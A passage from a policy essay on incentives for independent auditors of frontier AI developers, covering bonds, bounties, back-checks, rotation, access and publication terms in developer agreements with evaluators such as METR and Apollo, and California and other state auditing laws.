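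The condition does not account for an auditor's conscience, and nobody knows the value of q for AI audits. It also applies only to an auditor that has found a defect. An auditor that never looked has nothing to conceal, so penalizing only concealment could make careless work more attractive. *Corruptible Law Enforcers* (Mookherjee and Png, 1995) finds a similar effect in a model of a factory and a pollution inspector who might take bribes. A higher penalty for corruption can increase pollution, possibly because the hope of a bribe had motivated the inspector to look for violations. The paper still concludes that society should eliminate bribery, because it is an inefficient way to get inspectors to work.

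### Bonds and deferred pay

*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) proposes two methods for keeping police and other enforcers honest. One is to monitor them and pay them enough that they have a lot to lose. Suppose a bribe is worth $10,000 and the government has a one in four chance of catching an official who takes it. The official must stand to lose at least $40,000 if caught. The government could promise an extra $40,000 at retirement and withhold it from anyone it catches. The payment should come late because an official close to retirement has few future wages to lose.

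Such pay is expensive, but the government can recover the cost by charging new officials an entrance fee, as Becker and Stigler suggested. An official who pays $40,000 on joining and gets it back for honest service has in effect posted a bond.

An auditor could post a bond too, or let a fund hold back part of its fee. *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles* (1988) showed that pay which rises over time is not a perfect substitute for a bond posted at the start, because a new worker doesn't yet have much to lose. If a fund holds back $400,000 of an auditor's fee each year, it takes five years to reach the $2 million needed in the example when the chance of exposure is 40%. A bond would put the whole sum at risk from the first audit, but it would also keep out small auditors that can't raise the money. Either way, a neutral party has to hold the money and decide when the auditor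 forfeits it, because a developer that held it could punish a strict report by inventing a complaint.

In theory, a huge penalty with little checking deters as well as a smaller penalty with frequent checks. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, by Dickens, Katz and colleagues, gives two plausible reasons why companies still spend so much on watching their employees: the law restricts penalty clauses in contracts, and harsh punishments damage morale. Both could apply to auditors, who might also refuse to sign a contract that could bankrupt them over an honest mistake. So checking more often (raising q) is probably better than continuing to raise the penalty P.

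Higher pay doesn't help by itself. Ghana doubled police salaries in 2010, partly to reduce petty corruption on the roads. Using data on bribes from truck trips in West Africa, Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang found that the police then put more effort into collecting bribes and that the value of the bribes rose. In Becker and Stigler's terms, better pay only deters an official who believes he could lose his job for taking bribes. A generous audit fee without back-checks could fail in the same way.

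*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) proposes a version of the bond in which people who vet add-ons for AI agents put up a stake and lose part of it when they vote for the wrong verdict. In a simulation with 15 honest and five malicious auditors, fully honest auditors' stakes grew from 100 tokens to about 189 over 600 rounds. Auditors who were right 80% of the time reached about 148, while the malicious auditors' repeated dishonest votes drained their stakes. The scheme therefore tolerated honest mistakes in the simulation. But the analysis assumes that most auditors vote truthfully and that their combined verdict is correct. If most of them missed the same flaw, an auditor who correctly reported it would lose part of their stake.

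### Why bounties can dry up the audit market

Becker and Stigler preferred to reward enforcers for success rather than penalise them for misconduct. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) shows how this approach can fail in AI auditing.

The model has 50 auditors, 50 AI companies and a government that can't tell careful auditors from careless ones in advance. Each auditor first chooses whether to invest in good tests. The companies see this choice and then decide how to develop their systems, while racing each other to market. Safety costs money, and an unsafe company is faster but risks a disaster. In the main example, a careful auditor has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company. If it does, it slows the company to half the speed of a safe one. Careless auditors never catch unsafe companies. Companies can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when their auditor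 is careful. Over time, auditors and companies copy their more successful peers.

Before any government payment, careful auditors earn one unit less than careless ones, because good tests are expensive. The table shows what each earns if the government's payment is 1.2 units per company and companies behave safely only when the auditor is careful.

| Payment rule | Careful auditor | Careless auditor |
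|---|---|---|
| No payment | −1 | 0 |
| Same payment to everyone | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Payment only for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| Payment to everyone, withdrawn after a miss | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails however large it is, because a careful auditor deters the companies it audits and so has no violations to catch. Auditors learn to stop investing in tests, and the companies become unsafe again. The last rule works because it pays auditors for deterrence. Auditors keep the payment when nothing is wrong and lose it when they miss an unsafe company, as careless auditors do because they don't deter the companies they audit. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of careful work, although it must be larger if careless auditors sometimes catch unsafe companies by luck.

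*Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* supports part of this argument. Building on earlier work, it argues that enforcers who are rewarded for each detection may monitor less than the authority wants, because they foresee that strong deterrence would reduce their revenue. By contrast, *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021) argues that the right balance between rewards for success and penalties for misconduct minimises theft. Bova and colleagues found little room for such a balance. Their scheme still worked when bounties made up 10% of the payments but broke down at 20%. One likely reason for the difference is that the companies in their model can see how good their auditor is before they decide whether to be safe, while thieves usually know less about the police.

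The same problem can arise without a cash bounty. Bova and colleagues warn that a reputation system can act as a bounty if it gives its highest ratings to auditors who catch companies misbehaving. If evaluators win contracts mainly by finding dramatic failures, few will want to spend months confirming that a developer's controls work.

The result assumes that audits are compulsory, companies can observe the quality of their auditor, and nobody colludes. The positive effect is also weaker with ten AI companies than with 50, and the frontier market has few large developers. Most importantly, the result assumes that the government finds out about every miss, which seems too optimistic because most flaws don't cause a visible incident in any given year. If only one miss in ten were discovered, a careless auditor would usually keep its payment. The payment would then have to be more than ten times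 the extra cost of careful work for careful auditing to be the better choice.

Bova and colleagues also tested a fine on auditors who fail to prevent a disaster. A high enough fine removed careless auditing except where the risks were lowest. But they write that if careful auditors also had to fear large fines, there would probably be no auditors at all. A contract should therefore make an auditor forfeit money for skipping an agreed test or leaving out a finding, but not for missing a new kind of failure after running the agreed tests properly.

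### Committing to back-checks

Back-checks can reveal an auditor's misses before an incident does. They were part of the reform that made audits in Gujarat more honest. *Audit the Auditors* (2026) models a stakeholder, such as an investor or regulator, who commits to a level of verification before the auditor starts work. A higher level makes the auditor work harder. The stakeholder also chooses to verify more when the auditor has stronger incentives of its own, because such an auditor responds more to the threat of a check. This suggests that penalties and back-checks reinforce each other.

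Committing to checks in advance matters because once an audit is over, checking it can't change how hard the auditor worked. A regulator short of money will then be tempted to skip the check, and an auditor that expects this will work less hard. The contract should fix the share of audits to be checked, set aside money for the checks, and require that the audits be chosen at random.

If a back-check finds 80% of the defects that the first auditor hid, the regulator has to check about 42% of audits to raise q from 10% to 40%. The Gujarat scheme repeated only 20% of readings, but an auditor who falsified five readings still had about a two in three chance that a back-check would cover at least one of them. Random checks are much more likely to catch an auditor who cheats often than one who hides a single dangerous result, so the results that matter most for a release decision deserve a check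 every time.

The second team also has to be independent in a technical sense. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that an AI auditor built on the same model as the system it examines is likely to share its blind spots. The same applies to two human teams that run their tests with the same AI model. Suppose each team misses 20% of defects. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss a given defect 4% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 12%, so the back-check is much less useful than it looks.

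### Fixed terms, rotation and consulting

A contract that the developer can't cancel protects the auditor only until the auditor starts to think about renewal. The regulator can remove that concern through mandatory rotation, which makes the term non-renewable so that another auditor has to take over. This reduces V to almost nothing by the last year.

Financial auditors seem to become stricter when they are about to leave. Aier, Jones and colleagues studied the last year of audit engagements and found that outgoing auditors charged higher fees and issued more going-concern opinions and more adverse opinions on internal controls. Aier and colleagues suggest that these auditors were less likely to yield to client pressure. But some companies may have changed auditor because they expected a bad report, in which case the strictness caused the departure.

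An auditor with no future work at stake also has less reason to work hard. In an earlier version of the study, Aier, Jones and Schroeder (2013) concluded that auditors seemed to put lower-quality effort and resources into their final year. Rotation removes a reason to hide defects without giving auditors a reason to find them. The last audit of a term is therefore a good one to back-check, and a fund should hold any bond or deferred pay until that check is complete.

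Rotation also wastes expertise. In the example, where the first audit costs $5.5 million and each later one $1.5 million, an auditor that stays for nine years costs an average of $1.9 million a year. Changing auditor every five years raises this to $2.3 million, and every three years to $2.8 million. New auditors may also miss things an experienced one would recognise. A fund could reduce both problems by owning the testing tools and paying the old and new auditors to work together for a few months. I expect a single term of about five years would be a reasonable compromise, but nobody has tested this for AI.

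Consulting for the same client can undo the benefits of a good audit contract. Suppose the auditor in the example also earns $1.5 million a year in profit from consulting for the developer and expects this to continue for eight years. V rises from $4 million to $16 million. If a strict report carries the same 60% risk of losing all of it, P has to be $24 million even with back-checks, the same as it was with no consulting and no back-checks.

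The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the non-audit services that American auditors could sell to the companies they audit. Most academic studies suggested there was little evidence for this restriction. Falaschetti, Brown and Orlando argue that the design of earlier studies biased them against finding benefits from such rules, and they report stronger evidence on auditors' dependence on non-audit fees. The dispute matters for AI because consultants learn things about a developer's systems that an outside auditor may take months to discover. If auditors can't consult for the developers they audit, they lose some of that knowledge, and skilled people may leave auditing if consulting pays better.

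If auditors were banned from consulting for their own audit clients but not for other companies, they could keep their skills through that other work. But in frontier AI, the other companies are often the client's direct competitors, and a developer would have good reason to keep its competitors' consultants away from its unreleased models. Auditors could instead consult for companies that use AI systems but don't build them, although this work would teach them less about how developers train and secure their models.

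## Agreeing on access and publication before the work begins

A developer can put pressure even on an auditor that takes none of its money, because it decides what the auditor may see, which of the auditor's staff get access, what they may publish and whether they may return. Anthropic wants evaluators to be independent, for example by holding none of its shares and receiving none of its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Accenture doesn't meet that condition, because for now Anthropic pays it. An evaluator that does meet it still needs Anthropic's permission to do its work.

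### Access as a form of pay

In the condition for honest reporting, V is the value of future work from the developer. For an unpaid auditor, this is mostly the value of future access. Suppose a nonprofit raises $10 million a year, and would raise $3 million less if it could no longer test one leading developer's unreleased models. Over four years, access to that developer is worth $12 million, three times the future profits of the paid auditor in the earlier example. If a strict report has a 60% chance of ending the access, honesty costs the nonprofit $7.2 million on average. If a dishonest report has a 10% chance of being exposed, the nonprofit would have to lose more than $72 million from exposure for honesty to pay.

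These numbers are crude, because a nonprofit doesn't keep donations as profit and its staff may care more about safety than about the budget. But caring about safety can also be a reason to protect access, since evaluators who lose it can't find the next problem. METR took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research. Even so, The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the two organisations said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. OpenAI didn't have to threaten them for this worry to affect the report, though they stood by their findings.

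An auditor can sometimes keep its access after publishing a critical report. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that covers AI systems doing AI research, and published its view that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Five months later, Anthropic gave METR wider access than it gave any other evaluator. This is encouraging, but METR is the best-known organisation in the field, and many people would have noticed if Anthropic had dropped it. A less prominent evaluator can't rely on public attention to protect its access.

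### Three sets of terms

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. An assessor may publish its results for non-commercial research, but must leave out confidential information and get OpenAI's written approval first. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date, and anything the assessor produced by using that model. The assessor's own test results are therefore confidential at least until the model is released. If OpenAI never releases the version that the assessor tested, perhaps because it is too dangerous, the results can stay confidential for two years, or longer if they count as trade secrets.

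OpenAI says that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the publication clause doesn't limit the review to those grounds. Accuracy can also be disputed, because an auditor and a developer who disagree about a risk may disagree about which claims are accurate. The excerpts let an assessor disclose what a law or court order requires, as long as the assessor tries to limit the disclosure and lets OpenAI take part in the proceeding. A legislature could therefore get around much of the secrecy by requiring auditors to report certain findings to a regulator.

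Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October 2026, is much more generous. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute the redactions without revealing what it removed. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

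OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 vary by assessor. Apollo Research, which had tested earlier OpenAI models, has described its terms in the most detail. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names.

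| Term | OpenAI's excerpts, November 2025 | Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | OpenAI and Apollo, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Models meant for release, and more if a test needs it | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Code, data, training results and models for the agreed questions |
| Choice of interviewees | Not in the excerpts | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR | OpenAI selects, and Apollo can suggest names |
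| Approval to publish | OpenAI must approve in writing | Not needed | Apollo controls its conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence it prints |
| Grounds for redaction | Confidential information, defined broadly | Customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Right to disclose redactions | Not in the excerpts | Yes, and METR can dispute them | Yes, and Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |
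| Duration | Not in the excerpts | Not reported | Four months |
| Termination | Not in the excerpts | Not reported | Not reported |

METR's agreement with OpenAI covers misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a training stage in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment, meaning whether its models behave as intended, ITPro reported. It will have access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance. Goodfire has announced "deep access" to models and systems but has not defined the term.

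METR is working with both companies, so its skill and trustworthiness can't explain why it has broader access at Anthropic. OpenAI may have stronger reasons for caution, or METR may have had more bargaining power with Anthropic, whose chief executive had made the first public pledge. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

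Anthropic's terms are also less generous to other evaluators. The company is setting up three tiers, and evaluators in the first do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval. Those in the third, which so far includes only METR, also have access much like an employee's. SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review.

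This gives SecureBio something to gain from a review that Anthropic likes. Promotion works like a bonus, even if nobody intends it that way, and it goes to the auditors with the fewest rights to publish a complaint. Anthropic has a fair reason to start new evaluators on a lower tier, because they haven't yet shown they can keep secrets. It could remove most of the problem by publishing the conditions for promotion in advance and limiting them to security and competence.

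Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. The comparison holds for daily access, but a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors.

### What the developers fear

The developers' main worry is that evaluators will learn trade secrets and take them to competitors. The Indian Express reported that the companies were discussing having their own employees observe embedded teams and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The worry is reasonable, because METR's work at both Anthropic and OpenAI gives it knowledge that each company would like to have about the other, and both may soon sell shares to the public at enormous valuations. Access also creates a security risk, since a thief could use the account of any outsider who has access to an unreleased model. Long evaluations take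 up the developer's staff time and can delay a release.

The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Suppose a developer adopts a new design in which the model does more of its reasoning in a form people can't read. The developer might consider this a valuable secret, while an auditor might consider it the most important finding in the report. Even Anthropic's narrow list doesn't settle such a case, because it includes details of model architecture.

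Critics say the companies have also used confidentiality to seek more control than they need. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and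 protection from retaliation.

A ban on working for two developers at once could do more harm than good if it covered whole auditing organisations. Only a few dozen exist, and a developer could make the strictest one unavailable to other developers by hiring it for a small project elsewhere in the company. A ban that applied only to individuals would protect most of the same secrets, especially if the auditor kept its teams apart and people who had seen a developer's designs waited some months before working for a competitor.

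Having employees watch the auditor work is a worse idea. An observer may do little harm while the auditor runs tests in a laboratory, but is likely to make an employee more cautious in an interview. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

### Who may talk to the auditor

Interviews matter because an auditor can't ask for a document it doesn't know exists. Suppose 200 people worked on a training run, five of them know about a serious problem, and the developer approves 20 people for interviews. Even if the developer picks the 20 at random, the auditor has a 59% chance of interviewing none of the five. A developer that wants to hide the problem can raise this to 100% by leaving all five off the list.

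According to NPR, Apollo's terms require assessors to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them but isn't on OpenAI's list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, also pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

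Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. According to the announcement Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can disclose any refusal to confirm and explain how it limits the conclusions. These rules protect OpenAI from rumours and give it a reason not to refuse too often. But to ask for confirmation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard, and OpenAI may then be able to guess who said it.

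Employees had recently seen what might happen to people who worked closely with outside evaluators. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that the company told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He believed he was really dismissed for raising safety concerns, The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

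Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported Wang's account that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

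OpenAI says that all three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote in a statement, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that an internal investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described, and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI also told NPR, whose story KJZZ republished, that the three had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. METR declined to comment.

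OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Mowshowitz, who is sceptical of the company, concedes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that it may have good legal reasons for saying so little. Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. OpenAI didn't pull back completely. It signed a new agreement with METR in November, though a narrower one than METR wanted.

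But whoever is right, the dismissals can discourage candour. If employees don't know why their colleagues were dismissed, they are safest telling an auditor as little as possible. The three researchers' letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. An audit agreement could do this in a page that names the subjects employees may discuss without asking permission, the material they must never share, and someone outside their management who can answer questions about doubtful cases in writing. It should also protect employees from punishment for anything they tell the auditor within those rules. Clear rules would also help the developer, because an employee who leaked secrets could not claim that the rules were unclear.

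### Clauses that cost the developer little

A closed list of grounds for redaction lets a developer protect its secrets without judging the auditor's conclusions. The list also has to be narrow. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, and intellectual property could cover most of what a developer knows about its own models. Anthropic's categories are better because customer data and legally privileged documents are fairly easy to recognise. The agreement should also require the developer to name the ground for each passage it wants removed. A neutral expert who has signed the same confidentiality agreement could then settle disputes without publishing the secret.

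The auditor also needs the right to say that the developer removed material from the report, and whether that material was important. Suppose developers have removed an important unfavourable finding from ten of every hundred audit reports. If auditors can't mention redactions, readers can't tell which ten are affected and have to suspect all hundred. If auditors can mention them, those who wrote the other 90 can state that nothing important is missing. The right therefore does almost no harm to an honest developer and makes a favourable report more valuable to it. It should also cover access that the developer refused, because a developer can keep a damaging log out of the report by never showing it to the auditor.

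A publication deadline prevents a developer from blocking a report by not answering. The 2025 excerpts require written approval but set no time limit for it. An agreement could instead give the developer ten business days to request redactions, and the neutral expert another five to settle disputes. Silence from the developer would count as consent. The auditor would then publish the report without any passages still in dispute. If a passage describes a security flaw that attackers could use, the auditor should hold back only that passage for longer, so the developer has time to repair the flaw. METR also proposed timely publication in October.

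Finally, the developer should give up the right to end the agreement because of what the auditor finds. It still has to be able to remove an auditor who leaks secrets, but it could easily use this exception to remove one whose findings it dislikes. As the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals illustrates, outsiders often can't tell a genuine breach of confidentiality from a pretext. The agreement could let the developer suspend one person's access immediately but require a neutral party to confirm the breach before the developer can end the whole audit. The auditor would meanwhile keep the right to publish what it had already found.

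A ban on termination doesn't help an auditor whose agreement is about to expire. Apollo will publish two reports from its four-month pilot, one on the incentives that training creates and another on testing, internal use and whether anyone could detect bad behaviour. OpenAI has specified Apollo's access for only the first of two stages, and has agreed only preliminarily to the second of METR's two assessments. Apollo and METR may therefore have to report on their first piece of work while OpenAI still controls the terms of the next. OpenAI could remove this pressure with a small concession, by committing to both stages and the access for each before the first one starts. Letting someone else decide on renewal would be a larger concession, but it would protect the auditor more.

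These clauses reduce the chance that an auditor loses access because of a strict report (d in the condition for honest reporting), but only a duty to admit auditors could bring that chance close to zero. Even with these clauses, METR and Redwood would still have worried about whether developers would invite outsiders in again.

### How weak terms show in a report

Readers can often infer some of a contract's terms from the published report. METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June 2026 opens with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of the text. In a footnote, METR (2026) explained that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

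METR also wrote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was only for confidentiality, and that the review had not changed its conclusions or tone. METR considered it very reasonable for developers to check reports for secrets. There is no reason to doubt this account, but METR's freedom depended on OpenAI keeping an informal promise. If OpenAI had broken it, METR might not have been able to publish the note. The involvement of communications staff is also a warning sign. They may only have been coordinating the announcement, but engineers and lawyers can check a report for secrets without them, and a communications department's usual job is to protect the company's reputation.

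The wording of a redaction statement is also informative. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states on its first page that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This is useful because the investigators themselves judged what was important, though it doesn't cover evidence they never received. For an earlier report, on GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato instead listed the redactions in a comment on the online forum LessWrong. They included longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances, and he wrote that none had affected the conclusions. The list should have been in the report, where everyone who relied on the report would have seen it.

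A conclusion published without evidence can be a sign that the developer controlled what the auditor could print. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't remove the conclusion itself for being unfavourable. Keeping only the conclusion is better than losing both, but readers then have to trust Apollo, and OpenAI could dismiss an unwelcome conclusion as unsupported. Apollo should use its right to explain what kind of evidence is missing and how much weaker the published case is without it.

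Auditors can make such gaps easier to see by judging the evidence separately from the conclusion. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR assessed whether the report gave enough information, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed with the claim. This separation lets an auditor agree with a developer because of private evidence and still tell readers that the public evidence isn't enough. But METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave some of the private evidence out of its report. Unless an auditor is asked to review such omissions, only the developer has decided that the secrecy was necessary.

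## Licensing auditors, making them liable and insuring that liability

Better terms of access and publication help a careful auditor report what it finds, but to make a careless one look harder, it must also have something to lose. This potential loss is the quantity P in the condition for honest reporting. A regulator can fine the auditor or take away its licence, its client can sue for breach of contract, and people who relied on its report can sue for negligence. American lawmakers have so far concentrated on licences.

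### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register. SB 813 lets California designate some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs), a voluntary status for those with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit.

Starting 1 January 2029, CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) prohibits anyone from selling or carrying out a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems necessary for compliance with state law. Testing whether a model can break into computer networks, which frontier auditors often do, may therefore fall outside the law.

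A registered auditor may not have interests that would impair its independence, and it may not audit its own work. It may not assign anyone who, during the previous 12 months, had an important role at the developer in the subject of the audit. Its report must describe each deficiency, suggest remedies where appropriate, and disclose any important gaps in the auditor's access. The auditor must keep the evidence for ten years.

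An earlier draft of the law barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit, but the final version only forbids individuals to seek or accept such a job while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to join the developer soon afterward still has a reason to be lenient.

Both laws let the developer pay its auditor. Under SB 813, an IVO can charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). This rules out a fee for a pass. A bonus for accuracy, like the one in Gujarat, should still be legal if it depends on a back-check, though the wording could be read otherwise. The developer can still choose its auditor and drop it, and a market rate may be too low to pay for careful work, as it was in Gujarat.

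AB 1405's penalties are limited. An auditor that violates the law can lose its registration, and the state can refer it to the Attorney General. The auditor first gets written notice and a reasonable opportunity to correct the violation or contest its removal. A chance to correct is fair for a missing document, but an auditor that hid a defect shouldn't be able to keep its registration by sending a corrected report. The law contains no scale of fines and doesn't require insurance or capital.

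The state agency may investigate when somebody reports a violation, so enforcement depends heavily on complaints. AB 1405 forbids auditors from silencing or punishing employees who report them, which should help. But neither law provides for back-checks, and an outsider is unlikely to notice that an auditor skipped a test.

An IVO can lose its designation for misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records, weak cybersecurity or conduct that casts doubt on its competence. It could still work as an ordinary auditor if it kept its registration. AB 1405 treats accounting firms that follow their profession's standards as meeting its independence and reporting rules, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. This spares accountants a second set of rules, but the board may not be well suited to judge whether an auditor tested an AI system properly.

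On 18 September Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up the process. The state must now publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

### What an audit is worth in court

An early draft of SB 813 made certification an affirmative defence to claims for injury or property damage, so a developer could defeat a claim by proving it was certified. A later draft weakened this to a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would have assumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows a standard identified by the state is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

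These changes may explain why AI Frontiers' July 2026 essay, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, described SB 813 as a liability shield that had failed that session. But LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows that the state Senate had passed a rewritten version in January, and the Assembly passed the bill, without the shield, by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August.

A strong liability shield would have made lenient auditors more attractive. Suppose a developer faces a 2% chance of paying $1 billion in damages. A certificate that blocked every claim would be worth $20 million to it, ten times the $2 million audit fee in the earlier example. The developer would have a powerful reason to avoid any auditor that might refuse the certificate.

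The final law reduces that temptation, but it may also discourage audits. A law firm writing on Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but says the exact meaning is unclear. A "relevant" audit could also count against the developer. If a report lists a defect the developer never fixed, people harmed by the defect could use the report as evidence, and the auditor must keep it for ten years. A developer that expects a bad report may therefore decide not to have an audit, which both laws allow.

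### Illinois, Connecticut and Congress

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which Mondaq's *AI* (2026) describes as the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models. Compulsory audits guarantee work for auditors as a group, but a developer that can still choose its auditor can legally replace a strict one every year.

Connecticut enacted a pilot scheme in spring 2026. According to AI Frontiers, a company with a certificate from an approved IVO would be better placed in court but not immune, and the department responsible for consumer protection can approve no more than five IVOs. The limit should make approval valuable, so losing it would be a heavy penalty. But the department would hesitate to remove one of five, especially if the other four had no spare staff.

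The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs. The IVOs would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal officials, so a developer couldn't hide an unfavourable report. However, AI Frontiers notes that developers would typically select and pay their IVOs under all of these schemes. The bill was still waiting for a committee vote in the autumn, according to Jefferson Public Radio. An earlier discussion draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. If Congress revived that clause, it could displace some of the state rules before anyone had tested them in court.

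### The November 2026 recommendations

In his order, Newsom also asked four experts whether California should go further, for example by requiring developers to have an IVO on site, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. One of them, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, had developed the idea of "regulatory markets", in which developers must pay for oversight by government-licensed private regulators.

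The state published the resulting report on 18 November. It recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would license auditors and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or technical expertise.

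According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the experts want California to consider having officials assign auditors to developers. This proposal is more tentative, but it is the most important one for auditors' incentives because it would remove much of the developer's power over the auditor. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies.

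The experts also suggest funding a public computing service with a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors. This is probably a mistake, because the state would be taxing thorough audits more than quick ones. A 10% surcharge would add $200,000 to the cost of a $2 million audit but only $90,000 to that of a $900,000 audit. A charge on developers' spending on computing could raise the same money without this effect.

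These are only recommendations, and legislators could not introduce new bills until 7 December. None of the proposals that CalMatters lists would require auditors to have insurance or capital, so loss of the licence would remain the main sanction.

### Why regulators hesitate to revoke licences

In theory, losing a licence can be a sufficient penalty. If the auditor in the earlier example had six clients, revocation would cost it $24 million. That would be enough to keep it honest even with a 10% chance of exposure, provided the regulator always revokes the licence of an auditor it exposes. If the regulator does so only half the time, the expected loss from exposure falls to $12 million.

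Regulators have good reasons to hesitate before putting an auditor out of business. Clients abandoned the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal, but Scholl notes that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. AI auditing also has few firms, so a regulator needs lesser penalties that it is willing to use, such as a temporary ban on new clients or compulsory back-checks at the auditor's expense.

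The same problem arises between an IVO and the developer it certifies. Scholl points out that under the model promoted by the nonprofit Fathom, the only meaningful penalty an IVO can impose is to end the relationship, which would also end its own income from it. A developer that breaks a minor rule is therefore likely to go unpunished.

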